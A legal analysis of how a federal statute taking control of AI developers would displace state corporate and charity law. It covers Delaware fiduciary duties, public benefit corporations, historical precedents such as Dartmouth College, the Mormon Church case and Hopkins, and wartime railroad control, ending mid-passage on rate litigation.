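# Overriding state corporate and charity law when the US government takes control of AI developers

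## The state law that a federal takeover would meet

American companies get their legal existence from a state. Congress has no general law for chartering businesses, so the state that issued a company's charter sets the rules on who runs it, what duties its directors owe and who may sue them. Delaware is that state for most of the largest listed companies and most leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A charity supervised by state attorneys general controls OpenAI.

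No federal statute yet lets the government direct, run or partly own an AI developer. If Congress passed one (a *control statute*), it would conflict with some of this state law. The Constitution resolves such conflicts through *preemption*, in which valid federal law displaces state law. How much state law the statute displaced would depend on its wording and the kind of control it set up.

Suppose an official acting under a control statute orders an AI company to deploy a new model on military networks within a week. The directors have read the test results and think the model is not ready. They believe deploying it would damage the company and violate the public purpose in its charter. Shareholders may sue them in Delaware for breaching their duties if they obey, but refusing would break federal law and expose them to whatever penalties Congress attached.

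Disputes of roughly this kind have begun even without a control statute. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in early 2026 over the company's refusal to allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Later the government instead temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had judged ready for release, because of a reported way to bypass its safeguards. Being ordered to withhold a product can cost shareholders as much as being ordered to release it.

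Delaware law eases the directors' bind somewhat, because its courts treat obedience to law as part of a director's loyalty. A board may not knowingly have the company break the law, even if doing so would be profitable. If the order is valid and leaves no choice, a Delaware judge would be unlikely to punish directors for following it. Cases are harder when the order rests on doubtful authority and the board must decide whether to contest it, or when the order sets a goal and leaves the means to the company. Sometimes no order compels the company to act. According to the Cairo Review, the executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day pathway for giving officials access to models before release, and several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects such access. If a board agrees to a voluntary request, a court would review that choice like any other board decision.

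### Three forms of federal control

The government could leave the board in place and give it orders. The nearest existing tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the Biden administration used in 2023 to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results. The directors would keep their seats and their state-law duties, and the main legal question would be whether a federal order excuses them when a shareholder sues.

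The government could instead appoint a conservator, an official or agency that takes over the company and exercises the board's powers. Some statutes include a *succession clause*, which also gives the conservator the shareholders' powers. Federal regulators took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac this way in 2008. Because a conservator leaves the old directors little to decide, litigation shifts to whether the conservator owes anyone the duties that the directors owed, and whether shareholders can still sue in the company's name.

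The government could also take shares, perhaps with the right to name directors. The Trump administration has already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 the president showed interest in public stakes in the leading AI labs. Shareholding interferes with state law the least. A director chosen by the Treasury owes the corporation the same duties as any other director, and may not favor the Treasury at the company's expense. If a stake amounts to control, Delaware law ordinarily imposes duties on the controlling shareholder too. Whether anyone could enforce those duties against the United States depends on sovereign immunity, the rule that the government cannot be sued without its consent.

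One analyst, writing in the Cairo Review, expects federal control to escalate in stages, from reporting requirements to conditions on release, and then to government-directed capacity and classified work. The government would seize a developer outright only after those measures failed or a crisis hit. If this forecast is roughly right, privately chosen boards will be taking federal direction for a long time, and state fiduciary law matters most under that arrangement.

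### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes valid federal statutes "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to follow them. Regulations and orders that a statute authorizes have the same force, but an official's demand without legal authority does not override state law.

Courts sort preemption into three kinds:

- In express preemption, Congress writes the displacement into the statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, forbids states to enforce laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services.
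- In conflict preemption, a company cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) the Supreme Court threw out state-law claims that makers of generic drugs should have strengthened their warning labels, because federal law barred them from changing the labels on their own.
- In field preemption, Congress has taken over a subject so completely that no state rule survives, including one that agrees with federal law. States may not run their own registration schemes for foreign nationals, as the Court held in *Arizona v. United States* (2012).

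A control statute that did not mention state law would have to rely on field or conflict preemption, and neither looks dependable. Corporate governance is one of the most traditional subjects of state law, so a court would want strong evidence before concluding that Congress had occupied the field. Conflict preemption would help the directors in the deployment example only to the extent that Delaware law required them to refuse, which it usually does not. Courts applying Delaware law usually examine how directors reached a decision, including whether they read the material, had a personal stake, and acted in good faith. A board can meet those standards while obeying a federal order, so a judge could well find no conflict and let much of a lawsuit proceed. Anyone drafting a control statute would therefore want an express preemption clause.

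How broadly courts would read the clause is less settled. Since *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), the Supreme Court has presumed that federal law does not displace state law in areas that states have historically regulated, unless that was Congress's "clear and manifest" purpose. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Court said that it does not apply this presumption when a statute has an express preemption clause, and relies on the clause's plain wording instead. Lower courts have disagreed about how far that rule extends. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, kept the presumption in 2018 for subjects of traditional state regulation, while the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, dropped it in 2019. The same ambiguous phrase could therefore protect directors in Texas but not in Delaware, so a careful drafter would make the clause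 clear enough to satisfy the Third Circuit.

### What directors owe, and who may sue

Under the *internal affairs doctrine*, courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes about relations among a company, its directors and its shareholders, wherever the company has its offices. Anthropic is headquartered in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware, so a California judge would apply Delaware law to a claim that its directors breached their duties. The doctrine keeps a company from facing conflicting state rules on its internal governance. It allocates authority among the states and does not limit Congress, although federal courts generally borrow state law to fill gaps in federal statutes.

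Delaware's basic rule, in section 141(a) of its General Corporation Law, is that a corporation's business is "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors" unless the law or the charter provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the board but do not run the company. Whether to release a model is an ordinary management decision, so a federal deployment order takes away a choice that section 141(a) gives to the board.

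In making such choices, directors owe two *fiduciary duties*. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and Delaware courts find a breach only for gross negligence. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own and to act in good faith. It includes a duty of oversight. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation, explains that Delaware cases require boards to maintain systems to monitor risks that are "mission-critical" to the business, and that a board that does not try breaches its duty of loyalty. The presentation argues that for an AI company these are increasingly the risks its products pose to users. It cites *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit filed in August 2025, which alleges that the company overrode its safety team's request for more testing time so that it could launch before a competitor.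 Directors who deployed a model on federal orders, over similar objections from their own staff, would have a better justification than directors who did so to beat a competitor, but they would still need to show that they had considered the risk.

Under the *business judgment rule*, a court presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A plaintiff who cannot rebut that presumption generally loses, however badly the decision turned out. Delaware also lets a company's charter exempt directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, and large companies routinely include this exemption. Their directors then risk personal liability mostly for breaching the duty of loyalty through bad faith, self-dealing or a knowing violation of law.

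Shareholders enforce these duties through derivative or direct suits. In a *derivative suit*, a shareholder sues on the corporation's behalf, and any recovery goes to the corporation. Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) notes that these suits usually target alleged fiduciary misconduct. A *direct suit* concerns an injury to the shareholder's own rights. Delaware courts distinguish the two by asking who suffered the harm and who would receive the remedy. If a forced deployment led to a disaster that halved the company's value, the claim is derivative because the harm fell on the company, whereas a claim is direct if the government had the company cancel shareholders' votes.

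Before suing, derivative plaintiffs must also ask the board to bring the case or show why asking would be futile. A federal clause that barred only suits "on behalf of the corporation" would not block the voting-rights claim.

### Delaware's public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both *public benefit corporations* (PBCs), a type of for-profit company. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's public benefit, as stated in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity."

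Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explained the practical difference in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). When Elon Musk bid for Twitter in 2022, he offered so much more than advisers thought the company was worth that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner for a public forum. A PBC's directors could have weighed that concern against the money. By the same reasoning, a PBC board has stronger legal grounds than an ordinary board for turning down a lucrative government contract that it considers dangerous.

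Directors have firmer ground for refusing an order, but they are not obliged to refuse. Under the safe harbor in section 365(b), a director making a decision that involves the balance satisfies the fiduciary duties if the decision is informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Few decisions fail that last test. If two boards received the same deployment order, one could comply and the other fight it, and the safe harbor could protect both. Under the section, directors also owe no duty to the outsiders whose interests they balance, so a person harmed by the model has no claim under it. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who strikes the balance badly is not treated as having acted in bad faith or disloyally under the rules on damages and indemnification.

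Federal control could weaken the safe harbor, which requires an informed decision by disinterested directors. A 24-hour deadline makes it harder to argue that a decision was informed. A threat of personal penalties, or the offer of a government post, might let a plaintiff argue that the directors were not disinterested. Both arguments are untested, and a court may well be lenient with directors under federal compulsion.

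Section 367 limits who may sue over the balance. The plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. For a company on a national stock exchange, the requirement is the lesser of 2 percent and $2 million worth of stock. Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 as a $1.5 trillion company, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). At that valuation, 2 percent is $30 billion, but because the company is now listed, plaintiffs need only $2 million worth of stock, which a handful of wealthy employees could hold between them.

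OpenAI has not yet gone public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gives a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, at which a 2 percent stake would be worth $25 billion. The presentation on corporate law as AI law puts the OpenAI Foundation's holding at about 26 percent and Microsoft's at about 27 percent, with employees and other investors owning the rest. Realistically, only those two and perhaps a few of the largest funds could sue.

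The 2 percent threshold applies only to lawsuits that enforce the balancing requirement. A shareholder who alleges ordinary disloyalty, such as a director trading the company's interests for a personal favor from an official, does not have to meet it but must still meet the usual conditions for derivative suits.

Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep the company to its mission, and the trust votes through a single share with no economic rights. On the face of section 367, that share cannot satisfy the ownership test. The trustees can remove directors they elected but, oddly, could not sue over how directors balance competing interests unless other shareholders joined them.

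### Charities, and the attorney general's role

A *charitable corporation* has no shareholders. It holds its assets for a stated charitable purpose, and its directors owe duties of care and loyalty in pursuing that purpose. The intended beneficiaries are usually too numerous and loosely defined to go to court themselves (the OpenAI Foundation's are more or less everyone), so state law has the attorney general represent them. The attorney general can investigate, sue directors who misuse charitable assets, and challenge a transaction that would divert them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated with OpenAI for about a year before its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and they attached conditions to the change.

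A federal drafter who thought only about shareholders would overlook the state attorney general's power to supervise charities. That power does not come from owning stock, so a clause ending derivative suits would not affect it. A succession clause would not clearly displace it either, because the clause would give a conservator only the powers that shareholders and directors had.

### Where the developers hold their charters

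| Developer | Legal form | State of incorporation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unlisted PBC under the control of a charity, the OpenAI Foundation | Delaware (both) |
| Anthropic | PBC, listed since November 2026 | Delaware |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation listed since June 2026 | Texas (SpaceX); Nevada (xAI's holding company) |
| Google | Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation | Delaware |
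| Microsoft | Ordinary listed corporation | Washington |
| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation | Delaware |
| Amazon | Ordinary listed corporation | Delaware |

The states listed for the last four companies come from their annual reports filed in 2025. xAI, Musk's AI company, was a Nevada PBC for about a year in 2023 and 2024, then gave up the public-benefit form. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) records that SpaceX, a Texas corporation, acquired xAI's holding company on February 2, 2026. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) infers from Nevada filings that the holding company survived the merger, so it seems to be a subsidiary of SpaceX now. An order to xAI might therefore involve the duties of the subsidiary's board under Nevada law and those of SpaceX's board under Texas law.

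Texas law is considerably harder on plaintiffs. Since 2025 it has let listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3 percent of the stock, that a shareholder must own before bringing any derivative suit. SpaceX chose the maximum, a stake worth roughly $37 billion according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. In March 2026 a federal court upheld Southwest Airlines' use of an ownership threshold in *Gusinsky v. Reynolds*. The decision could reshape shareholder litigation in the state, according to National Law Review's *Ground Stop for Shareholder Derivative Proceedings in Texas* (2026), although SpaceX warns its investors that further challenges are possible.

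Texas has also written the business judgment rule into its code. A plaintiff must rebut the rule's presumption and then prove, with specific facts, a breach involving fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. SpaceX's bylaws ban class actions and send internal disputes to the Texas Business Court, with arbitration as a fallback.

A federal clause that barred claims "under the Delaware General Corporation Law" would not protect the directors of SpaceX or Microsoft. A clause that instead preserved shareholders' existing rights to sue would leave Anthropic's shareholders with a meaningful right and SpaceX's with one of almost no practical use.

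The charters also differ in who chooses the directors, which complicates any plan to obtain board seats by buying stock. According to Ortutay, Anthropic's trust elects three directors, other shareholders elect three, and the seventh needs both the trust's nomination and the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control. A special founders' share carries 50.1 percent of the vote for the shareholders' three seats, so the Treasury could buy every ordinary voting share on the market and still not elect one director on its own. At SpaceX, a separate class of stock, most of it Musk's, elects 51 percent of the board. A control statute giving the government seats at these companies would have to override their charters as well as state law, unless whoever holds the controlling shares consented.

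Companies can also change states. SpaceX itself held a Delaware charter until 2024.

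## 1819 to 1935: federal power over state charters and charities

A company that moves from Delaware to Texas replaces one state's corporate law with another's. Congress could try to go further by replacing the state charter with a federal one or dissolving the company. The most directly relevant cases on whether it has that power are old, and two of them concern charities.

### Dartmouth College and the Contracts Clause

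In 1769 the British crown granted a charter to the trustees of Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Almost fifty years later the trustees dismissed the college's president, John Wheelock, and he turned to the state legislature. The legislature amended the charter to authorize a new board, which gave Wheelock his job back, according to *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021). The old trustees refused to recognize the new ones, and for a time there were two Dartmouths, each with its own students and faculty. The old trustees sued the treasurer, William Woodward, who had sided with the state and kept the college's records and seal.

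In *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court ruled for the trustees, holding that the college's charter was a contract that New Hampshire could not rewrite without their consent. Article I, section 10 of the Constitution forbids states to pass laws impairing the obligation of contracts. Chief Justice John Marshall found every element of a contract in the charter's history. The founders had told the Crown that donors would give large sums once the college was incorporated, the Crown granted the charter, and the donors handed over their property in reliance on it.

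The ruling depended on Dartmouth being private. A legislature can reorganize a town or a state agency as it likes, since these are parts of the government. Dartmouth served the public, but Marshall saw it as a private charity funded by private gifts. According to an encyclopedia entry on *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, he misstated the history of the charter at every step to reach that conclusion. Even if he did, the legal rule did not depend on Dartmouth's history, and courts also applied it to business corporations.

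States soon had a way to avoid this limit. Justice Joseph Story wrote in a concurring opinion that a legislature could reserve the power to amend a charter when it granted one, as Cotter explains in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward*. Delaware reserves this power in section 394 of its General Corporation Law, so its legislature can change the rules for OpenAI and Anthropic without breaking any contract with them.

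Congress does not need a reserved power to change charters, because the Contracts Clause begins "No State shall." The Fifth Amendment limits Congress instead, by requiring due process and just compensation for property the government takes. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. R.A. Gray & Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court described the due process test for economic laws as less searching than the Contracts Clause test. If a control statute cancelled voting rights in Anthropic's charter, shareholders could not defeat it merely by showing that it impaired a contract. They would have to argue that Congress had acted irrationally, which almost never works, or that it had taken their property. A successful takings claim would normally bring them compensation rather than restore their votes.

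### Congress's own corporations

A month after the Dartmouth decision, the Court decided *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). Congress had chartered the Second Bank of the United States in 1816, Maryland had taxed it, and James McCulloch, cashier of its Baltimore branch, had refused to pay. Maryland argued that Congress had no power to charter a bank because the Constitution does not mention one.

Marshall replied that creating a corporation is always a means of carrying out other powers, and that Congress may choose any means that is appropriate, plainly adapted to a legitimate end and not prohibited. He based the bank on the powers to tax, borrow, regulate commerce and wage war. The commerce and war powers would comfortably cover a federal corporation that built AI models for the military and sold them nationwide. Congress could set the directors' duties in the federal charter instead of leaving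 them to Delaware law.

The Court also struck down Maryland's tax. Marshall wrote in the same opinion that states have no power to tax, impede or control the operations of valid federal laws. But this protection does not extend to every company in which the government has an interest. In *Bank of the United States v. Planters' Bank of Georgia* (1824), Marshall held that a government that becomes a partner in a trading company gives up its sovereign character in that company's business. By that reasoning, a Treasury stake in Anthropic would not by itself shield the company from suits under Delaware law.

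### How Congress dissolved a church's corporation

The strongest precedent for federal power over a charity comes from Utah. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints obtained a corporate charter in 1851 from the State of Deseret, a provisional government that church members had set up, and the legislature of Utah Territory later confirmed the charter. The church then taught and practiced polygamy. In 1862 Congress made bigamy a crime in the territories and annulled the charter so far as it supported polygamy. Congress also forbade religious and charitable corporations in any territory to hold real estate worth more than $50,000, apart from property they already owned.

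The government alleged in its complaint in *Late Corporation v. United States* (1890) that the church held about $2 million in real estate and $1 million in other property by 1887. In February 1887, Congress dissolved the corporation. It directed the US attorney general to sue for the real estate above the limit and to have a court wind up the corporation's affairs. The proceeds from the real estate would go to Utah's public schools. Congress exempted places of worship, parsonages and burial grounds. A receiver took charge of the property in November.

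The church's lawyers argued that the charter was a contract, as in the Dartmouth case, and that Congress had implicitly approved the charter by leaving it alone through 36 regular sessions. They also argued that even if the corporation was dissolved, its property belonged to its members. The church lost by six votes to three.

Justice Joseph Bradley, writing for the majority, addressed the charter first. Congress has complete legislative power over a territory, and the 1850 act organizing Utah had expressly kept the right to disapprove the territory's laws. The charter was one of those laws, so Congress could repeal it at any time.

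It was harder to decide what should happen to the property. Bradley explained that when a business corporation dissolves, whatever remains after its debts are paid belongs to its stockholders. A charity has no stockholders, so if no donor has a claim to its property, the government takes charge of it, but must respect the charitable purpose as far as that purpose is lawful.

Under the doctrine of *cy pres* (law French for "as near as possible"), when a charitable purpose becomes impossible or unlawful, a court asks whether the donor meant to give to charity generally or cared only about that one purpose. If the intention was general, the court directs the property to the lawful purpose closest to the original. One of Bradley's examples was a 1679 gift of land to educate Scots at Oxford, on the understanding that they would become Episcopal clergy in Scotland. Scotland soon re-established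 Presbyterianism, and the English courts continued to use the income to educate Scottish students at Balliol College but no longer required them to be ordained.

In England the Crown handled cases beyond a court's ordinary powers, acting as *parens patriae*, the guardian of people who cannot protect their own interests. Bradley held that in America this role falls to the legislature. Because the church had used its funds to promote polygamy and still claimed the right to do so, he concluded that the government could hold the property and put it to lawful charitable use.

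Chief Justice Melville Fuller dissented, joined by two colleagues. He wrote that Congress has only the powers the Constitution delegates to it and that none of them resembles the Crown's prerogative over charities. In his view, Congress could punish polygamy as a crime but could not confiscate property because of it. He also thought the majority had misused cy pres, since a court should not look for the purpose that most resembled the church's if that purpose was as wicked as the majority described.

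The decision rested almost entirely on Congress's special power over territories. Congress used that power directly to repeal the charter, and it could redirect the property only because, as Utah's supreme legislature, it could act as guardian of Utah's charities. Bradley quoted an earlier opinion holding that the Crown's prerogatives passed at independence to the people of the states, who keep them except where they have delegated some part to the federal government. That leaves the guardianship of Delaware's charities with the state. Congress could make a similar claim today over a charity chartered in the District of Columbia, where it also has a state legislature's powers, but the OpenAI Foundation is chartered in Delaware.

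The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints* describes the 1887 act as a law now considered to violate the First Amendment. That also makes the case an uncomfortable precedent for the government to rely on, even though an AI charity could not make the church's claim of religious freedom.

### What became of the church's property

The Court's final decree, in *Mormon Church v. United States* (1891), ordered that the personal property go to the lawful charitable uses closest to the original ones. A court-appointed official, called a master, was to propose a scheme, "unless in the meantime Congress should otherwise order."

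The church eventually got the money back, and none of it went to other charities. According to *United States v. Mormon Church* (1893), Utah's territorial supreme court rejected the master's scheme in November 1892 and appointed a trustee to spend the fund on the church's own poor and on building and repairing its houses of worship. The federal government appealed. Before the Supreme Court ruled, Congress passed a resolution in October 1893 returning the personal property to the church for its charitable work, on condition that buildings paid for from the fund not be used to teach that polygamy was right. In the preamble, Congress noted that members had donated the property and that the church had given up polygamy.

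The federal government returned the real estate in 1896, the year Utah became a state. *Gets Executive Approval*, a newspaper article from that April, reports that President Grover Cleveland signed the resolution restoring it.

The case is therefore a weaker precedent for permanently diverting a charity's assets than the 1890 opinion suggests. Even after the Supreme Court condemned the church's purposes, the Utah judges decided that the nearest lawful use of the church's money was helping its own members. Cy pres would support a control statute even less. The OpenAI Foundation's purpose of making AI benefit humanity is neither illegal nor impossible, so a court would have no reason to look for a substitute.

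### Hopkins and the limits on conversion

A state trying to stop Congress from converting a state corporation into a federal one would cite *Hopkins Federal Savings & Loan Assn. v. Cleary* (1935). The case concerned building and loan associations, which pooled their members' savings to make home loans. Wisconsin supervised its associations closely and exempted them from the income tax that other corporations paid. State law allowed an association to dissolve if the holders of two-thirds of its outstanding shares approved, but had no procedure for converting one into a federal corporation.

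The Home Owners' Loan Act of 1933 created federal savings and loan associations and let a state association convert into one by a shareholder vote held "as provided by the law under which it operates." In April 1934 Congress replaced those words with its own rule, which required 51 percent of the votes cast at a meeting, regardless of turnout.

Three Wisconsin associations voted to convert to federal charters. At the Hopkins Street association, all 5,973 shares represented were voted in favor, and 976 were absent. At the Northern association, 23,291 shares were voted in favor and 11 against, with another 12,006 absent. All three associations had permission from the federal board that ran the program, but not from Wisconsin.

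The state's Banking Commission argued first that Congress must have meant conversions to comply with state law, and second that, if it had not, the provision violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. A trial judge who heard two of the cases rejected both arguments, according to *State ex rel. Cleary v. Hopkins St. Bldg. & Loan Ass'n*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reversed that judge on the first argument and so did not decide the second.

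Justice Benjamin Cardozo, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, thought that reading impossible because Congress had deliberately removed the reference to state law. Congress had also shown that it could protect state law when it wanted to, by amending the banking statute in 1913 to forbid conversions that violated state law. Cardozo therefore had to decide the constitutional question, and held that Congress could not authorize these conversions over Wisconsin's objection.

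Cardozo worried partly about how far the power would reach. If Congress could convert an association on a 51 percent vote, it could lower the figure to ten percent or drop the vote, and do the same to almost any corporation. In his view, forming, supervising and dissolving these associations were matters of state policy, and another government could interfere only when that was reasonably necessary to exercise a power that the Constitution expressly gave it. By making conversion optional, Congress had conceded that state and federal associations could exist side by side, so destroying the state ones was not necessary to maintain the federal ones.

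The associations' best precedent was *Casey v. Galli* (1876). The Bank of New Orleans, a Louisiana corporation, had become a national bank by a vote of its stockholders and failed about two years later. The receiver sued a shareholder to help cover the bank's debts, and the shareholder argued that Louisiana had never authorized the change. The Court said the bank didn't need the state's authority. Cardozo set this precedent aside because nobody in that case had raised a constitutional objection and Louisiana had apparently accepted the conversion.

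He also had to explain why Wisconsin could sue. The Court had held in *Massachusetts v. Mellon* (1923) that a state may not sue to protect its citizens from a federal statute. But Wisconsin was acting against corporations it had created, and states had always sued to keep their corporations within their charters. It did not need to show a financial loss. It could also represent the shareholders who had missed the meetings and creditors whom nobody had consulted.

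That distinction still matters, because in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023) the Court repeated that a state cannot sue the federal government on its citizens' behalf. Delaware would probably do better to follow Wisconsin's example and ask a court to hold the company's directors to their state charter. The directors would then raise the federal statute as their defense, and the court would have to decide whether the statute was valid.

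### Would Hopkins stop a conversion today?

Cardozo kept the holding narrow, writing that the case raised no question about the war power, the power over interstate and foreign commerce, or eminent domain (the power to take property for public use in return for compensation). A control statute for AI would rest mainly on the war and commerce powers.

In *Hopkins Federal Savings & Loan Association v. Cleary* (1935), Justice Cardozo took it as obvious that Congress could not prohibit states from having building and loan associations. That assumption is weaker now, because from 1937 the Court read the commerce power far more broadly. In *United States v. Darby* (1941), it called the Tenth Amendment "but a truism," and a year later it let Congress limit the wheat a farmer grew for use on his own farm. Modern Tenth Amendment cases stop Congress from giving orders to state governments, but they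 would not obviously help Delaware, because a conversion statute need not order the state to do anything.

But the Court does not appear to have overruled *Hopkins*. It has had little occasion to do so in banking, because Congress still allows a state bank to become a national bank only if the conversion does not violate state law.

*Hopkins* would probably not protect Anthropic's Delaware charter. The company sells across state lines, its models have military uses, and it is an ordinary business in the sense that mattered to Cardozo, who stressed that building and loan associations were "more than business corporations." Congress would be wise to state in the statute why federal control could not work under a state charter, since Cardozo found no such necessity in the 1934 amendment. It might be safer to make conversion compulsory, because if it were optional, a court could repeat his argument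 that state and federal companies can coexist. But compulsion would strengthen the shareholders' Fifth Amendment claims, which Cardozo said would have been "urgent" if any dissenting shareholders had been parties.

State law would be harder for the federal government to override in the case of the OpenAI Foundation, because the Foundation is a charity under state supervision and much closer to the quasi-public bodies that Cardozo was protecting in *Hopkins*. If a court wanted to keep following *Hopkins*, a forced conversion of the Foundation would be a good case for doing so.

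### Converting a company or building a new one

Conversion is attractive because the same legal person continues under a federal charter and should therefore keep its contracts, leases, licenses and employees, although some contracts might let the other side withdraw. Shareholders would hold stock with whatever rights Congress chose to give it, and federal rules would govern the directors' future conduct. But the government would have to defend the statute against challenges based on *Hopkins* and against shareholders' claims that the government had taken their property.

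Creating a new federal corporation is much safer constitutionally. *Hopkins* left open whether Congress could charter new federal savings associations, and Wisconsin later contested that power too. In *First Federal Savings & Loan Ass'n v. Finnegan* (1937), a federal judge treated a new association as validly organized. The state lost again on appeal to the Seventh Circuit in *First Federal Savings & Loan Ass'n of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (1938), and the Supreme Court dismissed its petition in *Martin v. First Federal Savings and Loan Association* (1939) without deciding the question. The Seventh Circuit still cited *Loomis* in *United States of America v. Joseph W. Nowak* (1971) to support Congress's power to spend for the general welfare.

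Investors in a new federal corporation would also have fewer grounds for complaint. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the Supreme Court refused to let shareholders of a federal savings association challenge the conservatorship provisions of the act under which it was organized. Courts would probably treat anyone who bought shares in a federal AI company the same way. If Congress converted the stock of Anthropic's present shareholders against their will, they could argue that they had never accepted the federal terms.

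A new corporation would start with no models, data, chips or staff, and the government would have to buy the assets or take them. Section 271 of Delaware's corporation law requires a company's board and the holders of a majority of its outstanding voting stock to approve a sale of substantially all its assets. A taking needs no such approval but requires just compensation, which for a company of Anthropic's size could be far more than Congress wanted to spend. Some suppliers' contracts might not be transferable, and the researchers could decline to move.

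The old company would also survive under state law. Its directors would still owe duties to shareholders, who might sue them for accepting too low a price. If the seller were a charity, the payment would be charitable property, still under the state attorney general's supervision. These constraints may not matter much to the government, since it would have the models and no longer need the seller.

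Congress did something similar in the 1970s, when it required bankrupt northeastern railroads to transfer their lines to a new company, Conrail, although it gave Conrail a state charter. Litigation over what the government owed the old railroads' estates went on for years.

A federal AI corporation might also be bound by the Bill of Rights. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for First Amendment purposes, because Congress had created it to pursue federal goals and the government had permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. A user banned for political speech has no First Amendment claim against Anthropic, but might well have one against a federal corporation built on Amtrak's model.

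## Wartime control from 1917 to 1952, and legal protection for obeying orders

When the United States took over the railroads during the First World War, the government ran the tracks, trains and stations itself. The companies that owned this property continued to exist under state law, with their own boards and shareholders. The government did not convert them to federal charters or create a new corporation to replace them.

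In August 1916, Congress authorized the president to take possession of transportation systems in wartime. Woodrow Wilson took possession of the railroads at noon on December 28, 1917, and put them under a Director General, Treasury Secretary William McAdoo. Congress set the terms three months later in the Federal Control Act of 1918. The act is still a useful model because Congress had to decide which state laws would apply to businesses the federal government was running.

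### The state laws that Congress kept

Section 10 of the act kept federally controlled railroads "subject to all laws and liabilities as common carriers" (businesses that transport goods or people for anyone who pays), whether those came from state statutes, federal statutes or the common law. Customers and workers could sue as before, in the same courts, and the defendant could not argue in its defense that the railroad was now an arm of the federal government. But a plaintiff who won could not seize a locomotive to collect the judgment, because the act protected all property under federal control from seizure.

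State law did not apply where it was inconsistent with the act, with another federal statute on railroad control, or "with any order of the President." The last exception mattered most, because the president could displace state rules one order at a time and Congress did not have to predict which ones would get in the way. A control statute for AI could use the same device, though it would make the law somewhat less clear. A railroad's lawyers could not tell from the statute alone which state laws still applied, and had to check the Director General's numbered orders as well.

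Section 15 contained a *saving clause*, a provision that keeps a statute from displacing other laws. It preserved the states' taxing powers and their "lawful police regulations," except where these affected troop movements, war materials, government supplies or "the issue of stocks and bonds."

Neither section mentions directors' duties to their company. Section 10 covers the laws that applied to railroads as carriers, and "police regulations" would not ordinarily describe fiduciary law. The issue of securities was the only part of corporate finance where Congress plainly limited state power. Directors' duties under state law presumably still applied to whatever decisions the boards continued to make.

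### What was left for the boards

Wilson's proclamation let railroad directors and officers continue their work until McAdoo, the Director General, ordered otherwise, and McAdoo soon took operations away from them. Managers had to cut ties with their companies and work only for the new Railroad Administration. Financial History (2024) describes how McAdoo filled regional posts with experienced railroad executives and told them to suspend their dedication to their own companies.

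The boards kept control of the companies' finances, under the president's supervision. The act let the government guarantee each company a yearly payment of up to its average operating income for the three years ending in June 1917, and the government kept anything the railroad earned above that. A board could sign an agreement on those terms or seek more. If it sought more, a panel of three referees would report on what payment was fair, and either side could then go to the Court of Claims. In the meantime, the company could receive up to 90 percent of the estimated amount.

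A company could pay its usual dividend, but it needed the president's approval to pay a larger one or to issue stock or bonds. The president could order it to build track or provide equipment, and the company could claim compensation for any resulting loss.

A shareholder who thought the board had accepted too little compensation from the government would have had a familiar kind of complaint under state law, and nothing in the act ruled it out. If the government took over an AI company's data centers and models in the same way, the board's main remaining job would be to negotiate the price with the government, and shareholders would have good reason to want the board's duties enforced.

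Congress also let the government buy the railroads' securities, with the Treasury secretary representing the United States "in the same manner as a private holder thereof." This provision put a principle much like that of *Planters' Bank* into a statute, and Congress could do the same for a federal stake in an AI developer.

Congress limited federal control of the railroads to the war and at most 21 months after the proclamation of peace. The railroads returned to private control on March 1, 1920 (Groff, 2021, *The Railway Control Act*).

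### Why the states lost control of rates

In May 1918 McAdoo set new rates for every railroad under his control, including rates for journeys within a single state, which the states had regulated until then. North Dakota sued in February 1919. Its supreme court ordered the Director General and the Northern Pacific's officers to go back to the lower rates on file with the state.

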